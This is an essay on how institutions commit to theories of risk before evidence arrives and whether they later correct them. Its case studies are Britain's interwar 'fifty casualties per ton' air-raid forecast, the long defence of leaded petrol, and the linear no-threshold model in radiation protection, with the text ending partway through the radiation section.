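# How institutions commit to a theory of risk before the evidence arrives, and whether they can correct it

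## What it means to lock in a theory of risk

A theory of risk is an institution's working account of what can go wrong with a technology, how, and at which point somebody can stop it. Regulators, companies and research communities usually need one before they have much evidence, because they have to decide what to test, whom to protect and what to forbid, and those decisions depend on a guess about the form the harm will take. If the guess is bad, the institution may correct it when evidence arrives, or may keep it because too much has been built on it. This problem arose with petrol additives, radiation, nuclear reactors and engineered organisms, and it has arisen again with artificial intelligence, where companies and governments write rules partly against harms that nobody has yet observed.

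Britain's interwar forecast of air-raid casualties is a useful first case because the raids eventually came and officials could count the actual casualties.

### Fifty casualties per ton

In 1924 the Air Staff, the planners of the Royal Air Force, needed to estimate how many people a ton of bombs would kill or injure in a city. They had records of sixteen night raids on London in 1917–18, which caused 1,088 casualties, and they estimated that the raiders had dropped 21 tons. They rounded the resulting 52 casualties per ton to fifty and assumed that a third of the casualties would die. Richard Titmuss traced the estimate through government files for *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), the official history of Britain's wartime social services. In its opening chapter, *The Expected Attack*, he found that the official estimate didn't drop below fifty for sixteen years.

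Over the same years the expected weight of attack kept rising, from 100 tons on the first day in the 1924 estimate to 644 tons a day in the 1937 estimate. Each time, departments multiplied the new tonnage by fifty to estimate casualties. Titmuss reports in his second chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, that in 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated planning for war, assumed sixty days of bombing and estimated 600,000 dead and 1,200,000 injured. That total implies roughly 600 tons a day (50 × 600 × 60 = 1,800,000).

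The multiplier was weaker than it looked, and Titmuss went through its faults in a long note. The official history of the air war put the tonnage nearer 24.5. Two raids accounted for over forty per cent of the casualties. The total also included 130 people hit by anti-aircraft shells and 28 killed or hurt in a rush for a shelter. Excluding those 158 people and using the larger tonnage lowers the ratio from fifty to about 38. A fixed ratio also made little sense over sixty days of bombardment, since people would leave the city and each further ton would cause fewer casualties. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the fifty had come from.

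German bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain over the whole war (62,464 in Titmuss's fuller count), seriously injured 86,000 and slightly injured about 149,000. Titmuss's chapter *Arithmetic of Stress* puts the casualty rate in London and other large cities at fifteen to twenty per ton. The tonnage forecast was also too high, at least for London, but most of the error came from the casualties-per-ton multiplier. By December 1941 German aircraft had dropped about 57,000 tons on the United Kingdom, more than the 36,000 tons implied by the sixty-day forecast, but over a much longer period.

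The forecast had consequences long before anyone could check it. The Home Office considered mass burials in lime, because coffins would have needed 20 million square feet of timber a month. The Ministry of Health issued a million burial forms to local authorities. London's Commissioner of Police asked for about 17,000 soldiers to control the exodus and prevent panic at the stations. A committee of psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one.

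The harm was greatest in hospitals. In April 1939 a Cabinet committee set a target of 300,000 beds for air-raid casualties, according to *Preparations*, Titmuss's chapter on planning the emergency medical service. When war broke out that September, hospitals sent about 140,000 patients home to make room. A hospital social worker whose account appears in *Hospitals in Transition* said they included people with operable cancer, children in plaster, and infectious tuberculosis patients returning to crowded homes with young children. The expected mass attack did not come that autumn. Over the entire war, hospitals treated about forty per cent fewer air-raid casualties than the number of patients they had sent home in roughly two days.

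The planners were very worried about deaths but not enough about housing. According to *Arithmetic of Stress*, a ton of high explosive on a large city killed four or five people, while about eighty were made temporarily homeless and another thirty-five lost their homes permanently. The scale of homelessness surprised the authorities. Psychiatrists, meanwhile, found their consulting rooms deserted once the bombing began, as The Spectator (1950) noted in its review of Titmuss's book.

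Some of this was defensible. Officials had a duty to plan for the worst, and a forecast becomes less accurate when it prompts people to build shelters and evacuate children. The Germans also waited a year before attacking London in force, which gave the country time to prepare. Titmuss allowed for all this and still thought the gap between forecast and outcome was far too wide for technical explanations alone. He pointed to uncritical use of the old evidence, a lack of research on high-explosive bombs and an inflated idea of German air power. The emergency hospital scheme did some lasting good by bringing better equipment and specialist centres to hospitals that badly needed them.

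### Lock-in, correction and legal rank

The air-raid forecast had all the parts of a theory of risk. The harm was mass death and panic in London. The mechanism was a knock-out blow from the air, with fifty casualties per ton of bombs. The third part was where to intervene. Stanley Baldwin had told the House of Commons in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through", so much of the civil planning dealt with the aftermath on the ground.

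An institution is locked in to a theory of risk when it keeps the theory because changing it would be difficult, even when the evidence supports another. The change may be expensive, start a quarrel with a more powerful department, or embarrass the institution by reversing its position. A theory can also last for decades without lock-in, because it is right or because nothing better has turned up. An institution can be locked in to the belief that something is harmless as firmly as to the belief that it is dangerous.

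A correction is a change in a rule or practice made because of evidence about the risk. Changes made for political or commercial reasons do not count, even when they move the rule in the right direction. The emergency hospital scheme underwent both a change that was not a correction and one that was. Between September 1939 and May 1940 the Ministry of Health released over 1,000 institutions with about 85,000 beds. According to Titmuss, the government still thought the danger from the air as great as before. It gave up the beds because sick civilians needed them and many of the institutions were unsuitable for casualties anyway, so the change was sensible but not a correction. The later change was based on evidence from the heavy raids. Officials had feared that over 400,000 casualties might be in hospital after four weeks of bombing, but in September 1940, the worst month, the number on any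 one day never exceeded 7,380. By November, according to *Hospitals in Demand*, it was clear that the target of 300,000 beds could be reduced.

Legal rank is the level at which an institution fixes a rule: company policy, guideline, regulation or statute. It determines who can change the rule and how fast. The Air Raid Precautions Act had required local authorities to provide casualty clearing hospitals. When the government decided in June 1938 to run one national hospital service, it had to agree with those authorities on who would pay, and the negotiations lasted until December. The multiplier of fifty had no legal rank. It was recorded in memoranda, and the Air Staff could have revised it in an afternoon. It still survived for sixteen years, so a low legal rank does not by itself make a theory easy to dislodge.

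### Why early choices harden

David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still steer it easily but doesn't know enough about its effects to choose a direction. By the time the effects are plain, people depend on the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that this knowledge comes late because early technologies are still changing, and their effects appear only after people have deployed them, scaled them up and built social and economic life around them. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse, an idea later used in designs for revisable rules. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that people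 cite him more often than they engage with his arguments.

The Collingridge dilemma concerns the technology, but something similar can happen to the institution's beliefs about the technology. Path dependence is the better concept for describing this. It means that a present arrangement depends on early choices that later became hard to reverse.

The best-known model of lock-in comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order. Some prefer A and others prefer B, but each technology also becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Someone who prefers B gets a value of b from it and only a from A, plus a bonus of s for each person who has already adopted whichever one she picks. She will still choose A once its lead in adopters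 exceeds (b − a)/s. If b − a is 10 and s is 1, a lead of eleven is enough. People who prefer A will choose it too, so from then on everyone chooses A and its lead keeps growing. Arthur showed that one of the technologies is certain to reach such a lead eventually. The random order of arrival decides which one, and the winner may be the one that would have served people worse in the long run.

Paul Pierson brought the argument into political science in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He thought the effect would often be stronger in politics than in markets, because there is no falling price to show that a policy is failing, politicians tend to have short time horizons, and the people who design institutions often deliberately make them hard to change.

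The increasing returns to a theory of risk come from several sources. One is that staff train in it, and people who have spent years on one hazard are good at seeing that hazard. The Home Office dwelt on gas in its early civil defence circulars and planned a school for anti-gas instructors. Another source is compliance costs. Organisations that have paid to satisfy a rule may prefer to keep it, especially if they also receive money under it. The government was paying London's voluntary hospitals £100,000 a week for beds meant to stay empty, and *Hospitals in Transition* describes how their governors resisted when the Ministry of Health wanted about a fifth of those beds back for the sick.

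Rules that depend on a theory also help lock it in. Civil defence planners used a casualty ratio to calculate how many first-aid posts and rescue parties were required, so a new ratio would have meant redoing those calculations. Reputations matter too. The Ministry of Health could not dispute the estimates with the Air Staff, because nobody in a health department could match the Air Staff's standing on bombing.

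Economists have disputed how much path dependence explains. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for a supposedly better typewriter keyboard layout was poor, so that layout's failure to win proved little. The same objection applies to theories of risk, because calling one locked in requires showing that a better-supported alternative was available at the time, not only in hindsight.

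### How a theory can shield itself

High switching costs only partly explain lock-in, because an institution also uses its theory of risk to decide where to look. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given data, illustrates the problem.

Suppose an official in 1938 is weighing two hypotheses. On the first, a ton of bombs causes fifty casualties in a city; on the second, seventeen. She thinks the first is four times as likely, so her odds are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. (The probabilities in this example are invented.) When new data arrive, the rule is:

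new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if fifty is right ÷ probability of the data if seventeen is right)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose she sends all her analysts to count German bombers. Their count helps her estimate the tonnage, but it is equally probable whether a ton causes fifty casualties or seventeen, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her odds stay at 4 to 1. A hundred more counts would leave her odds unchanged, because each would also have a likelihood ratio of 1.

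Suppose she instead obtains casualty records from a long series of raids on a foreign city, and they show about seventeen casualties per ton. She would expect such a result half the time if seventeen is right but only one time in twenty if fifty is right, so the likelihood ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1. Her odds on fifty fall to 0.4 to 1, and her confidence in it drops from 80 per cent to about 29 per cent.

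This differs from ordinary stubbornness, which evidence can overcome. If somebody starts at 99 to 1 in favour of fifty, two independent results of that kind bring her to roughly even odds, and a third takes her below ten per cent. But with a likelihood ratio of 1, no amount of data changes her view, though she reasons correctly at every step. The mistake is in the choice of what to measure. People in the institution may even feel well informed, because they keep collecting data.

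Something close to this happened in Britain. The Air Staff revised its tonnage estimates in 1934, 1937 and 1939. Research on the effects of high-explosive bombs could have tested the multiplier, but hardly any existed in the mid-1930s because the government would not pay for it. Chemical defence researchers, by contrast, had been studying gas for years. When casualty data came in from Spain, the planners first used an extreme sample. In March 1938 a group of raids on Barcelona reportedly caused 3,000 casualties with 42 tons of bombs, and the Air Raid Precautions Department raised its ratio to 72 casualties per ton. Raids noticed because they were unusually deadly will show a high ratio under either hypothesis, so they do little to distinguish the two.

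### Three tests

Three questions help to distinguish lock-in from a theory that lasted for good reasons: whether there was contrary evidence at the time, whether it reached people with the standing to act on it, and whether the rule changed because of it. If there was no contrary evidence, the theory's survival isn't evidence for or against lock-in. If evidence existed but never reached the decision-makers, the problem was how information travelled, and the difficulty of changing the rule may have had little to do with it. Answering the third question means checking the reasons people gave and the timing of the change, because rules often change for reasons unrelated to the risk.

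The result for the air-raid forecast is mixed. Contrary evidence existed by the middle of 1939, when the Home Office received figures for nearly the whole bombing of Barcelona, which showed 17.2 casualties per ton from 730 tons of bombs. In May a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona had told the Ministry of Health that the civil war brought no marked increase in acute mental illness.

It is harder to say whether the institution could see this evidence. Titmuss could not establish from the files whether the Barcelona figures reached all the divisions concerned, or what weight anyone gave them. Officials in the Ministry of Health's new hospital division had privately disbelieved the Air Ministry's estimates since 1938, and asked whether a country with so many casualties could go on fighting at all. But they did not share their doubts with other departments, and when they consulted the Minister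 for the Coordination of Defence, he repeated the Air Ministry's latest figures, along with the ratio of 72.

Evidence did change the rule, but only after bombs had fallen on London for weeks. Between 1924 and 1938, the figure of fifty looks more like an unexamined guess than a locked-in theory. The case for lock-in is moderate and rests on the last year or two before the raids. The fuller Barcelona figures arrived a few months before war broke out, so ordinary administrative slowness could explain much of the delay.

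### Decades and centuries

Writers on the long-term future use "lock-in" for something much larger. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill described "value lock-in", in which one set of values comes to govern the world and persists for centuries or many times longer. The worry is that humanity would lose the ability to change course at all. Institutional lock-in lasts years or decades and binds one agency, company or field, while the society around it stays free to argue, compete and legislate.

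That freedom also usually ends institutional lock-in. Rival agencies publish different numbers, courts and elections intervene, or the hazard occurs and people count the casualties. A civilisation-wide lock-in would require most of those outside pressures to fail at the same time, and no error in risk regulation has come close to that.

The smaller kind of lock-in could still plausibly contribute to the larger. An institution whose theory leads it to measure only one route to disaster could miss a slow, irreversible change along another, much as Britain's planners overlooked the people whom bombing would leave homeless while they prepared for mass deaths. A mistaken theory could also move from guideline to statute to treaty, until very few people had the power to revise it. The worst combination would be a mistaken theory and a hazard that strikes only once and leaves nobody able to respond,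 because nobody could then correct the theory as Britain corrected its hospital plan, with evidence from surviving the first raids.

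## Leaded petrol and the belief that low exposure was safe

Tetraethyl lead is an oily liquid that stops knock, the uneven, explosive burning of fuel in an engine. Researchers at General Motors discovered this effect in 1921, and petrol containing a few cubic centimetres of it per gallon went on sale in February 1923. Unlike Britain's air-raid planners, who overestimated a danger, the companies and officials who defended leaded petrol underestimated one. For about forty years they maintained that the small amounts of lead reaching the public did no harm.

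### The deaths and the conference

In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers who processed tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died, and 35 others developed tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes how reporters then uncovered earlier deaths at DuPont and General Motors plants. A labour group, the Workers' Health Bureau, counted 11 dead and 149 poisoned by May 1925, while *The Ethyl conflict & the media* (Kovarik) gives at least 17 deaths. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, the companies' joint venture, suspended sales on 5 May 1925.

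The Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference for 20 May, although no federal law allowed him to forbid the product. Nearly everyone there accepted that factories could handle the concentrated liquid more safely, but they disagreed about the exhaust. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, calculated that a person would inhale about half a milligram of lead in ten hours on a busy street, and cited an estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that treating all American petrol would spread 50,000 tons of lead a year across the country. Henry Vaughan, Detroit's health officer, had interviewed 170 men who handled the fuel and found no illness he could attribute to it. David Edsall, also of Harvard, thought the hazard was clear but its size unknown, and said only long and careful studies could settle the question.

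Robert Kehoe, a young physician hired by General Motors in 1924 to investigate its plants, told the conference that the companies would stop selling leaded petrol at once if anyone could show "an actual hazard" to the public, but would not abandon so valuable a product because of opinions. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, treats this rule as the industry's main defence for the next four decades. Critics had to prove harm while sales continued, and Ethyl's own scientists soon did most of the research that could have supplied the proof.

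### Two hundred and fifty-two men

The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of seven experts. The committee examined 252 men in Ohio. It compared 77 chauffeurs who had used leaded petrol for about two years with 36 who had not, and 57 garage and filling-station workers who handled it with 21 who did not. The other 61 men worked in factories with heavy lead dust. The committee's report, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, January 1926), found "no good grounds for prohibiting" the fuel, provided that proper regulations controlled its distribution and use.

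This was a reasonable reading of limited evidence. The subjects were adult workers with at most a few years' exposure, so the study could detect quick poisoning in healthy men but could show almost nothing about children, or about anyone after twenty years. The committee knew this, and wrote that even the slight storage of lead it had observed might eventually cause chronic disease, and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". It wanted Congress to pay for further work under the Surgeon General.

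Nobody had a duty to follow that advice. Kehoe argued that because there was no sign of immediate danger, the industry should pay for the studies, and the Public Health Service agreed. Rosner and Markowitz report that Ethyl and scientists it employed did the later research. Sales resumed in June 1926. Nriagu notes that newspapers widely described the report as a clean bill of health, which the committee had not given. By the early 1970s, American petrol contained more than 270,000 tons of lead a year, more than five times Aub's estimate.

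### Kehoe's four claims

Kehoe became medical director of Ethyl and head of the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, which the lead industry had built for him. His theory of risk began with the claim that lead in the human body is natural. In 1924 Aub and his colleagues had written that people without industrial exposure carried no lead. Kehoe used more sensitive methods and found it in ordinary people's food, blood, urine and faeces. The geochemist Clair Patterson, who became his chief opponent, conceded in *Lead Pollution*, a manuscript from the late 1960s, that Kehoe had disproved the established experts on this point. But Kehoe mistakenly treated the lead levels typical of an industrial country as natural.

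He also claimed that the body gets rid of the lead it takes in. After a period of steady exposure, his volunteers excreted about as much as they absorbed. His finding may well be right, but it doesn't show that the lead is harmless. Suppose a body absorbs *a* micrograms a day and excretes a fixed fraction *k* of all the lead it holds. The amount it holds, *B*, stops rising when *kB* = *a*, or *B* = *a*/*k*. Someone who absorbs ten times as much lead will also reach a balance, but with ten times as much lead in the body.

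Kehoe's third claim was that lead causes harm only above a threshold. He told a Senate committee in 1966 that doctors had not found lead poisoning in infants and young children with less than 0.08 milligrams of lead per 100 grams of blood (about 80 micrograms per decilitre). But he defined lead poisoning by its clinical symptoms, such as colic and paralysis. A child whom lead had only made slower to learn did not count as a case, so the absence of cases below the threshold could not rule out that kind of harm.

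The last claim, that the public was far below the threshold, depended on the other three. The average American had a blood lead level of about 25 micrograms per decilitre, a little under a third of Kehoe's limit of 80. That is a narrow margin for a whole population, and it is reassuring only if lead does no harm between those two levels.

### Controls who had absorbed lead

People noticed in 1925 that Kehoe's comparisons were flawed because his control animals, which were supposed to be free of lead, had absorbed it. He explained that Ethyl had stored returned cans of concentrated fluid in the building, and that dust from the cans had got into the room. He recruited men as human controls through an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold leaded petrol, and screened out those who had held jobs involving lead. The first ten he analysed all had lead in their excreta, which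 he said surprised him as much as anyone.

Edsall told the conference that it would have to disregard the results, because either Kehoe had overlooked some exposure or his laboratory had made an error. Howard Haggard of Yale thought the lead was real and came from petrol. He was probably wrong about the source in Columbus, where paint, food and water pipes are more likely, but he was right that finding lead in everybody could mean that everybody was exposed. Kehoe concluded instead that lead was a normal part of the body. In the 1930s he looked for controls with less exposure to lead in rural Mexico and found lead there too, in villagers who ate from lead-glazed pottery.

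Suppose garage workers average 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (an invented figure) and the controls average 25. The fuel would seem to raise blood lead by a fifth. But if an unpolluted person would have had less than 1, both groups are heavily contaminated and the study has measured only the small difference between them. Such a result is about as likely whether or not lead is harming the whole population, so, like the count of German bombers in the earlier example, it could not show that Kehoe was wrong.

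### Patterson's estimate

Patterson, of the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject by accident while measuring traces of lead in rocks to find their age. He had to learn to keep industrial lead out of his samples. He then found that young surface seawater held more lead than old deep seawater, and began to suspect that industry had contaminated the whole environment.

Patterson had no uncontaminated people to measure, so in a paper of September 1965 he estimated how much lead such a person would contain. Plants take up calcium readily and largely exclude heavier metals, and animals repeat the filtering when they eat the plants. Patterson could observe how strongly each step favoured calcium over barium, a heavy metal that industry had spread less widely, and he used that as a guide to lead. Soil contains about 2,000 times as much calcium as lead. He estimated that the ratio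 would rise to about 12,000 in clean plants and 500,000 in clean mammals. An adult has roughly a kilogram of calcium, so the natural amount of lead in the body would be 2 milligrams, the figure he gives in *Lead Pollution*. The typical American carried a few hundred milligrams. Patterson checked his estimate against the amounts of other metals in the body that are close to lead in the periodic table.

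Caltech's *Lead*, a summary from October 1965, sets out his comparison of daily absorption:

| Source | Natural (micrograms a day) | Typical American (micrograms a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1 | 20 |
| Water | 0.05 | 1 |
| Air | 0.004 | 10 in cities, 1 in the country |

A city dweller takes in lead at about thirty times the natural rate, before counting tobacco. Patterson's group also compared lead isotopes, forms of the metal whose proportions vary with the ore. The proportions in Los Angeles air, San Diego petrol and snow on a remote Californian mountain matched, but differed from those in prehistoric sediment off the coast.

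The isotopes were strong evidence that industrial lead had spread everywhere. The estimate that lead in people had risen a hundredfold was an extrapolation that assumed lead behaved much like barium. Patterson had no direct evidence of illness at ordinary levels, so his statement that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult" was partly a guess. Even so, he had undermined Kehoe's first claim, because if natural levels were so low, a level of 25 could not be assumed safe just because most people had it.

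### The rule changes

The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the power that Cumming had lacked to restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In January 1973 the agency required oil companies to make some lead-free petrol available, because lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that new cars would soon use to clean up other pollutants. This was an important change, but not a correction in the sense used here, since it did not depend on whether lead harmed anyone.

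A second rule limited lead in petrol to protect health. The EPA had been considering such limits since 1971 and finished them on 28 November 1973, after environmentalists sued and a court gave it thirty days to decide. Refiners had to reduce lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon across all their petrol. The agency had concluded that nobody could identify the exact amount of airborne lead that was dangerous, so it asked instead how much lead from the air added to people's exposure from food and paint.

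Ethyl and other companies challenged the rule, and in December 1974 a panel of three judges struck it down by two votes to one. The full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The companies argued that the EPA had to prove that lead from petrol, by itself, caused actual harm. Judge Skelly Wright answered that a hurricane can endanger a town without ever hitting it. The court held that the EPA could act on "a significant risk of harm" and could consider lead from all sources together, since it all mixes in the blood. The agency still needed a rational basis in the evidence, but Kehoe's 1925 standard no longer protected leaded petrol.

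The D.C. Circuit rejected Kehoe's theory but kept part of it. The court accepted that everyone has 10 to 40 micrograms of lead in 100 grams of blood, even where the air contains almost none, and treated lead in the diet as practically uncontrollable. Patterson had estimated a natural level below 1 microgram and blamed industry for most of the lead in food.

### Teeth and blood

The best evidence of harm at ordinary levels came later. Blood mainly reflects lead exposure in recent months, but baby teeth store lead for years. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist, and his colleagues therefore collected baby teeth from more than 2,000 first- and second-grade pupils in two towns near Boston. In 1979 they reported on 58 children with high tooth lead and 100 with low, none of whom had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The high-lead group averaged about four points lower on an IQ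 test after adjustment for factors such as parents' intelligence and mother's education. Teachers, who did not know the lead results, also reported more distraction and disorganisation at each higher level of lead.

The psychologist Claire Ernhart criticised the study's selection of children and its statistics, and in 1983 an EPA panel decided that the study neither supported nor refuted an effect. Needleman reanalysed the data, and the agency later accepted the finding. In 1991 Ernhart and Sandra Scarr, both of whom had worked as expert witnesses for lead companies, accused him of scientific misconduct. Inquiries by his university and the federal government found errors in how he had described his methods but no misconduct.

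Other researchers found evidence of harm at levels well below Kehoe's threshold. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children, and found that IQ was about seven points lower at a blood lead level of 30 micrograms per decilitre than at 2.4. More than half of that loss occurred below 10, an eighth of Kehoe's threshold. The studies were observational, and poverty is associated with both lead exposure and low test scores, but the pattern held across several countries after adjustment.

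A national health survey found that the average lead level in Americans' blood fell from 14.6 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 9.2 in 1980, a drop of 37 per cent, while the lead used in petrol fell by roughly half. Joseph Annest and colleagues showed in 1983 that changes in the survey's sample or laboratory did not explain the decline. Less lead in food and paint may have contributed. But a mostly natural level would not fall by more than a third in four years, so Kehoe's first claim failed the most direct test it ever had.

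The survey helped to change the rule again. The Reagan administration had considered relaxing the limits, but in 1985 the EPA lowered the limit to 0.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol, starting in 1986. In 1990 Congress passed an amendment that banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1 January 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021, though small piston-engined aircraft were still using it.

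### Was it control of research or poor measurement?

One explanation for the long delay is that the industry controlled the research. The best evidence comes from contracts and letters that Rosner and Markowitz found in government archives. General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test leaded exhaust, and in 1923 asked it not to issue progress reports to the press. By June 1924 the company had the right to comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later Ethyl obtained the right to approve them. Kehoe wrote that his laboratory was the only source of new information on standards for lead. *Round and Round It Goes*, a history of research on childhood lead poisoning, also describes American lead research after the early 1920s as dominated by the industry.

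The alternative explanation, that nobody could have done much better with the instruments of the time, has some merit. Aub's methods had missed lead in ordinary people, and Patterson relied on clean techniques that geochemists developed decades later. The effect Needleman found was a few IQ points, which takes many children and careful statistics to detect. Even an honest follow-up of garage workers in the 1930s would probably have missed it.

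But poor instruments don't explain why no independent group carried out the follow-up. The 1926 committee thought the "exact methods now available" were good enough. Kehoe could already detect lead in people with no known exposure. Repeated measurements by a laboratory with no stake in the answer might have shown levels rising with traffic, or at least tested whether they did. The monopoly probably delayed the follow-up by decades. Patterson's work, which received money from the Public Health Service and the Atomic Energy Commission, shows how much one independent group could do.

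Control of American research only partly explains why leaded petrol lasted. Britain had its own laboratories and did not ban general sales until 2000. Refiners everywhere had come to depend on the additive. Patterson argued in *Lead Pollution* that oil companies had bought lead year by year to avoid investing in better refineries, and that by the 1960s switching completely had become much riskier than it would have been at the start.

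The case for lock-in is therefore strongest after 1965, when contrary evidence was public and had reached Congress. Before then, the theory survived largely because the people who held it also decided what to measure. Correcting it required independent evidence about exposure and an agency with the legal power to act on a risk. It did not require a measurement of the loss of IQ, since the EPA adopted its health rule six years before Needleman published his results.

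## Radiation protection and the straight-line dose model

Robert Kehoe assumed that lead was harmless below a threshold and left his critics to prove otherwise. Since the late 1950s, radiation regulators have assumed the opposite, that even the smallest dose carries some risk of cancer, so anyone who wants looser rules has to show that low doses are safe. Nobody has shown that, or proved that the lowest doses cause cancer, and the question was still open when American regulators proposed to rewrite their rules in 2026.

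### Risk in proportion to dose

The assumption is called the linear no-threshold (LNT) model. It has one equation:

excess risk of fatal cancer = coefficient × dose

Radiation doses are measured in sieverts, a unit that accounts for the different biological effects of different kinds of radiation. American rules use the rem, which is a hundredth of a sievert. A chest X-ray gives about 0.1 millisieverts (mSv), and natural sources give most people 2 or 3 mSv a year. The usual coefficient for the risk of dying of cancer is about 5 per cent per sievert, so 1 mSv adds a risk of 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. About 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers (all cancers except those of the blood), so an extra millisievert raises that risk from 20 per cent to 20.005 per cent.

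Problems arise when people use the equation to total deaths across large populations. It gives 500 deaths if ten million people each receive 1 mSv, and also if a billion people each receive 0.01 mSv, a tenth of a chest X-ray. Nobody has measured the coefficient at 0.01 mSv, so the second total comes entirely from extending the line far below the data. The uncertainty about each person's risk is also multiplied by a billion, and the true total could be zero. In 2007 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body whose advice most countries follow, warned against predicting deaths in this way from trivial doses to large populations. But if the line is right, the deaths are real even though nobody could identify the victims, and a rule that ignored tiny doses would let many polluters each add a small dose.

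### From fruit flies to a rule for reactors

The American geneticist Hermann Muller showed in 1927 that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies. He used very high doses, and later experiments suggested that mutations rose in proportion to dose. Radiation safety at the time relied on a "tolerance dose", which the body could supposedly withstand day after day. Muller campaigned against it, and in his Nobel lecture of December 1946 he said that mutations had no threshold dose.

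In 1956 a genetics panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, whose members included Muller, took the same position. The panel worried mainly about inherited damage from bomb tests and medical X-rays. It recommended that the public's average exposure from artificial sources stay below 10 roentgens, roughly 0.1 sieverts, during the first thirty years of life. The next year the geneticist Edward Lewis argued that leukaemia in bomb survivors and irradiated patients also fitted a straight line. Since then, studies of the survivors' children have not shown a clear rise in inherited disease. Geneticists adopted the model because of concern about inherited harm, but it now depends on evidence about cancer.

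If every dose carries some risk, doses below the legal limit are not perfectly safe, and it makes sense to reduce them further where that is cheap. The ICRP advised in 1959 that doses should be "as low as practicable", and later changed this to "as low as reasonably achievable", or ALARA. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) dates the principle's introduction in the United States to 1971. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian reactors and most radioactive materials, last overhauled its standards in 1991. The commissioners admitted then that nobody had firmly established whether very low doses cause cancer, but they kept LNT as a matter of policy because they had no convincing evidence of a threshold.

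Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts, has argued in many papers that this history is a scandal. A month before the Nobel lecture, Muller received a manuscript by Ernst Caspari, who had exposed flies to low-rate radiation for three weeks and found no more mutations than in unexposed flies. Calabrese charges that Muller knew of this evidence and publicly denied that it existed. He also accuses the 1956 panel of leaving out some members' estimates of genetic damage, which made the experts appear to agree more closely than they did.

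The replies to Calabrese vary in strength. Curt Stern, in whose laboratory Caspari worked, suspected that Caspari's unexposed flies had mutated unusually often. He and Delta Uphoff reported in 1949 that further experiments fitted a straight line, though Calabrese disputes those too. The physicist Jan Beyea argued in 2016 that Calabrese had taken quotations out of context and mistaken ordinary scientific disagreement for deceit. Calabrese also has a stake in the matter, as a leading advocate of hormesis, the idea that small doses of harmful agents do good. He seems to be right that Muller sounded more certain in Stockholm than the fly data justified. Even if Calabrese is right about everything that happened in 1946 and 1956, this would show only that the Academy adopted the model badly. Determining whether low doses cause cancer requires human data that neither Muller nor the panel had.

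### Why low doses resist testing

Suppose researchers follow 500 people who each received 1 sievert. About 100 of them would die of solid cancer anyway, and chance would typically move that number by about 9 in either direction. At a risk of 5 per cent per sievert, the radiation would add 25 deaths. The researchers would probably notice an increase nearly three times the chance variation.

At 10 mSv, a hundredth of the dose, radiation would add a quarter of one death to the same group. In a larger group, the excess deaths would grow in proportion to the number of people, n, but the chance variation would also grow, in proportion to √n. The ratio of the excess to the chance variation is therefore proportional to dose × √n, and to keep that ratio constant, n must rise with 1/dose². A dose 100 times smaller needs 10,000 times as many people, or 5 million. About a million of them would die of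 solid cancer anyway, give or take 900, and radiation would add 2,500. For 1 mSv the study would need 500 million people, more than the population of the United States.

A bigger sample doesn't remove bias either. If the 5 million exposed people smoked slightly more than the comparison group, and this raised their ordinary cancer death rate from 20 to 20.2 per cent, smoking would add 10,000 deaths, four times as many as the radiation. Almost any feasible study of doses of a few millisieverts therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the count of German bombers, and should hardly change anybody's mind.

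### Bomb survivors and nuclear workers

The most important evidence comes from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Life Span Study has followed survivors of the bombings since 1950, estimating each person's dose from their location and shielding. Kotaro Ozasa and colleagues reported in 2012 on about 86,600 survivors, of whom 10,929 had died of solid cancer by the end of 2003. The researchers attributed roughly 500 of those deaths to radiation. For someone exposed at 30, the risk of dying of solid cancer at 70 rose by 42 per cent per gray. (For gamma rays, which matter most here, a gray equals a sievert.) The best estimate of a threshold was zero, although the data could not exclude one as high as 0.15 grays.

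The atomic bomb survivors received their doses almost instantly, whereas workers and the public receive theirs over years, which gives cells time to repair damage. Regulators allow for this by roughly halving the slope of the dose-risk line at low doses. Studies of nuclear workers test that adjustment more directly, because the workers wore dosimeters and accumulated small doses over whole careers.

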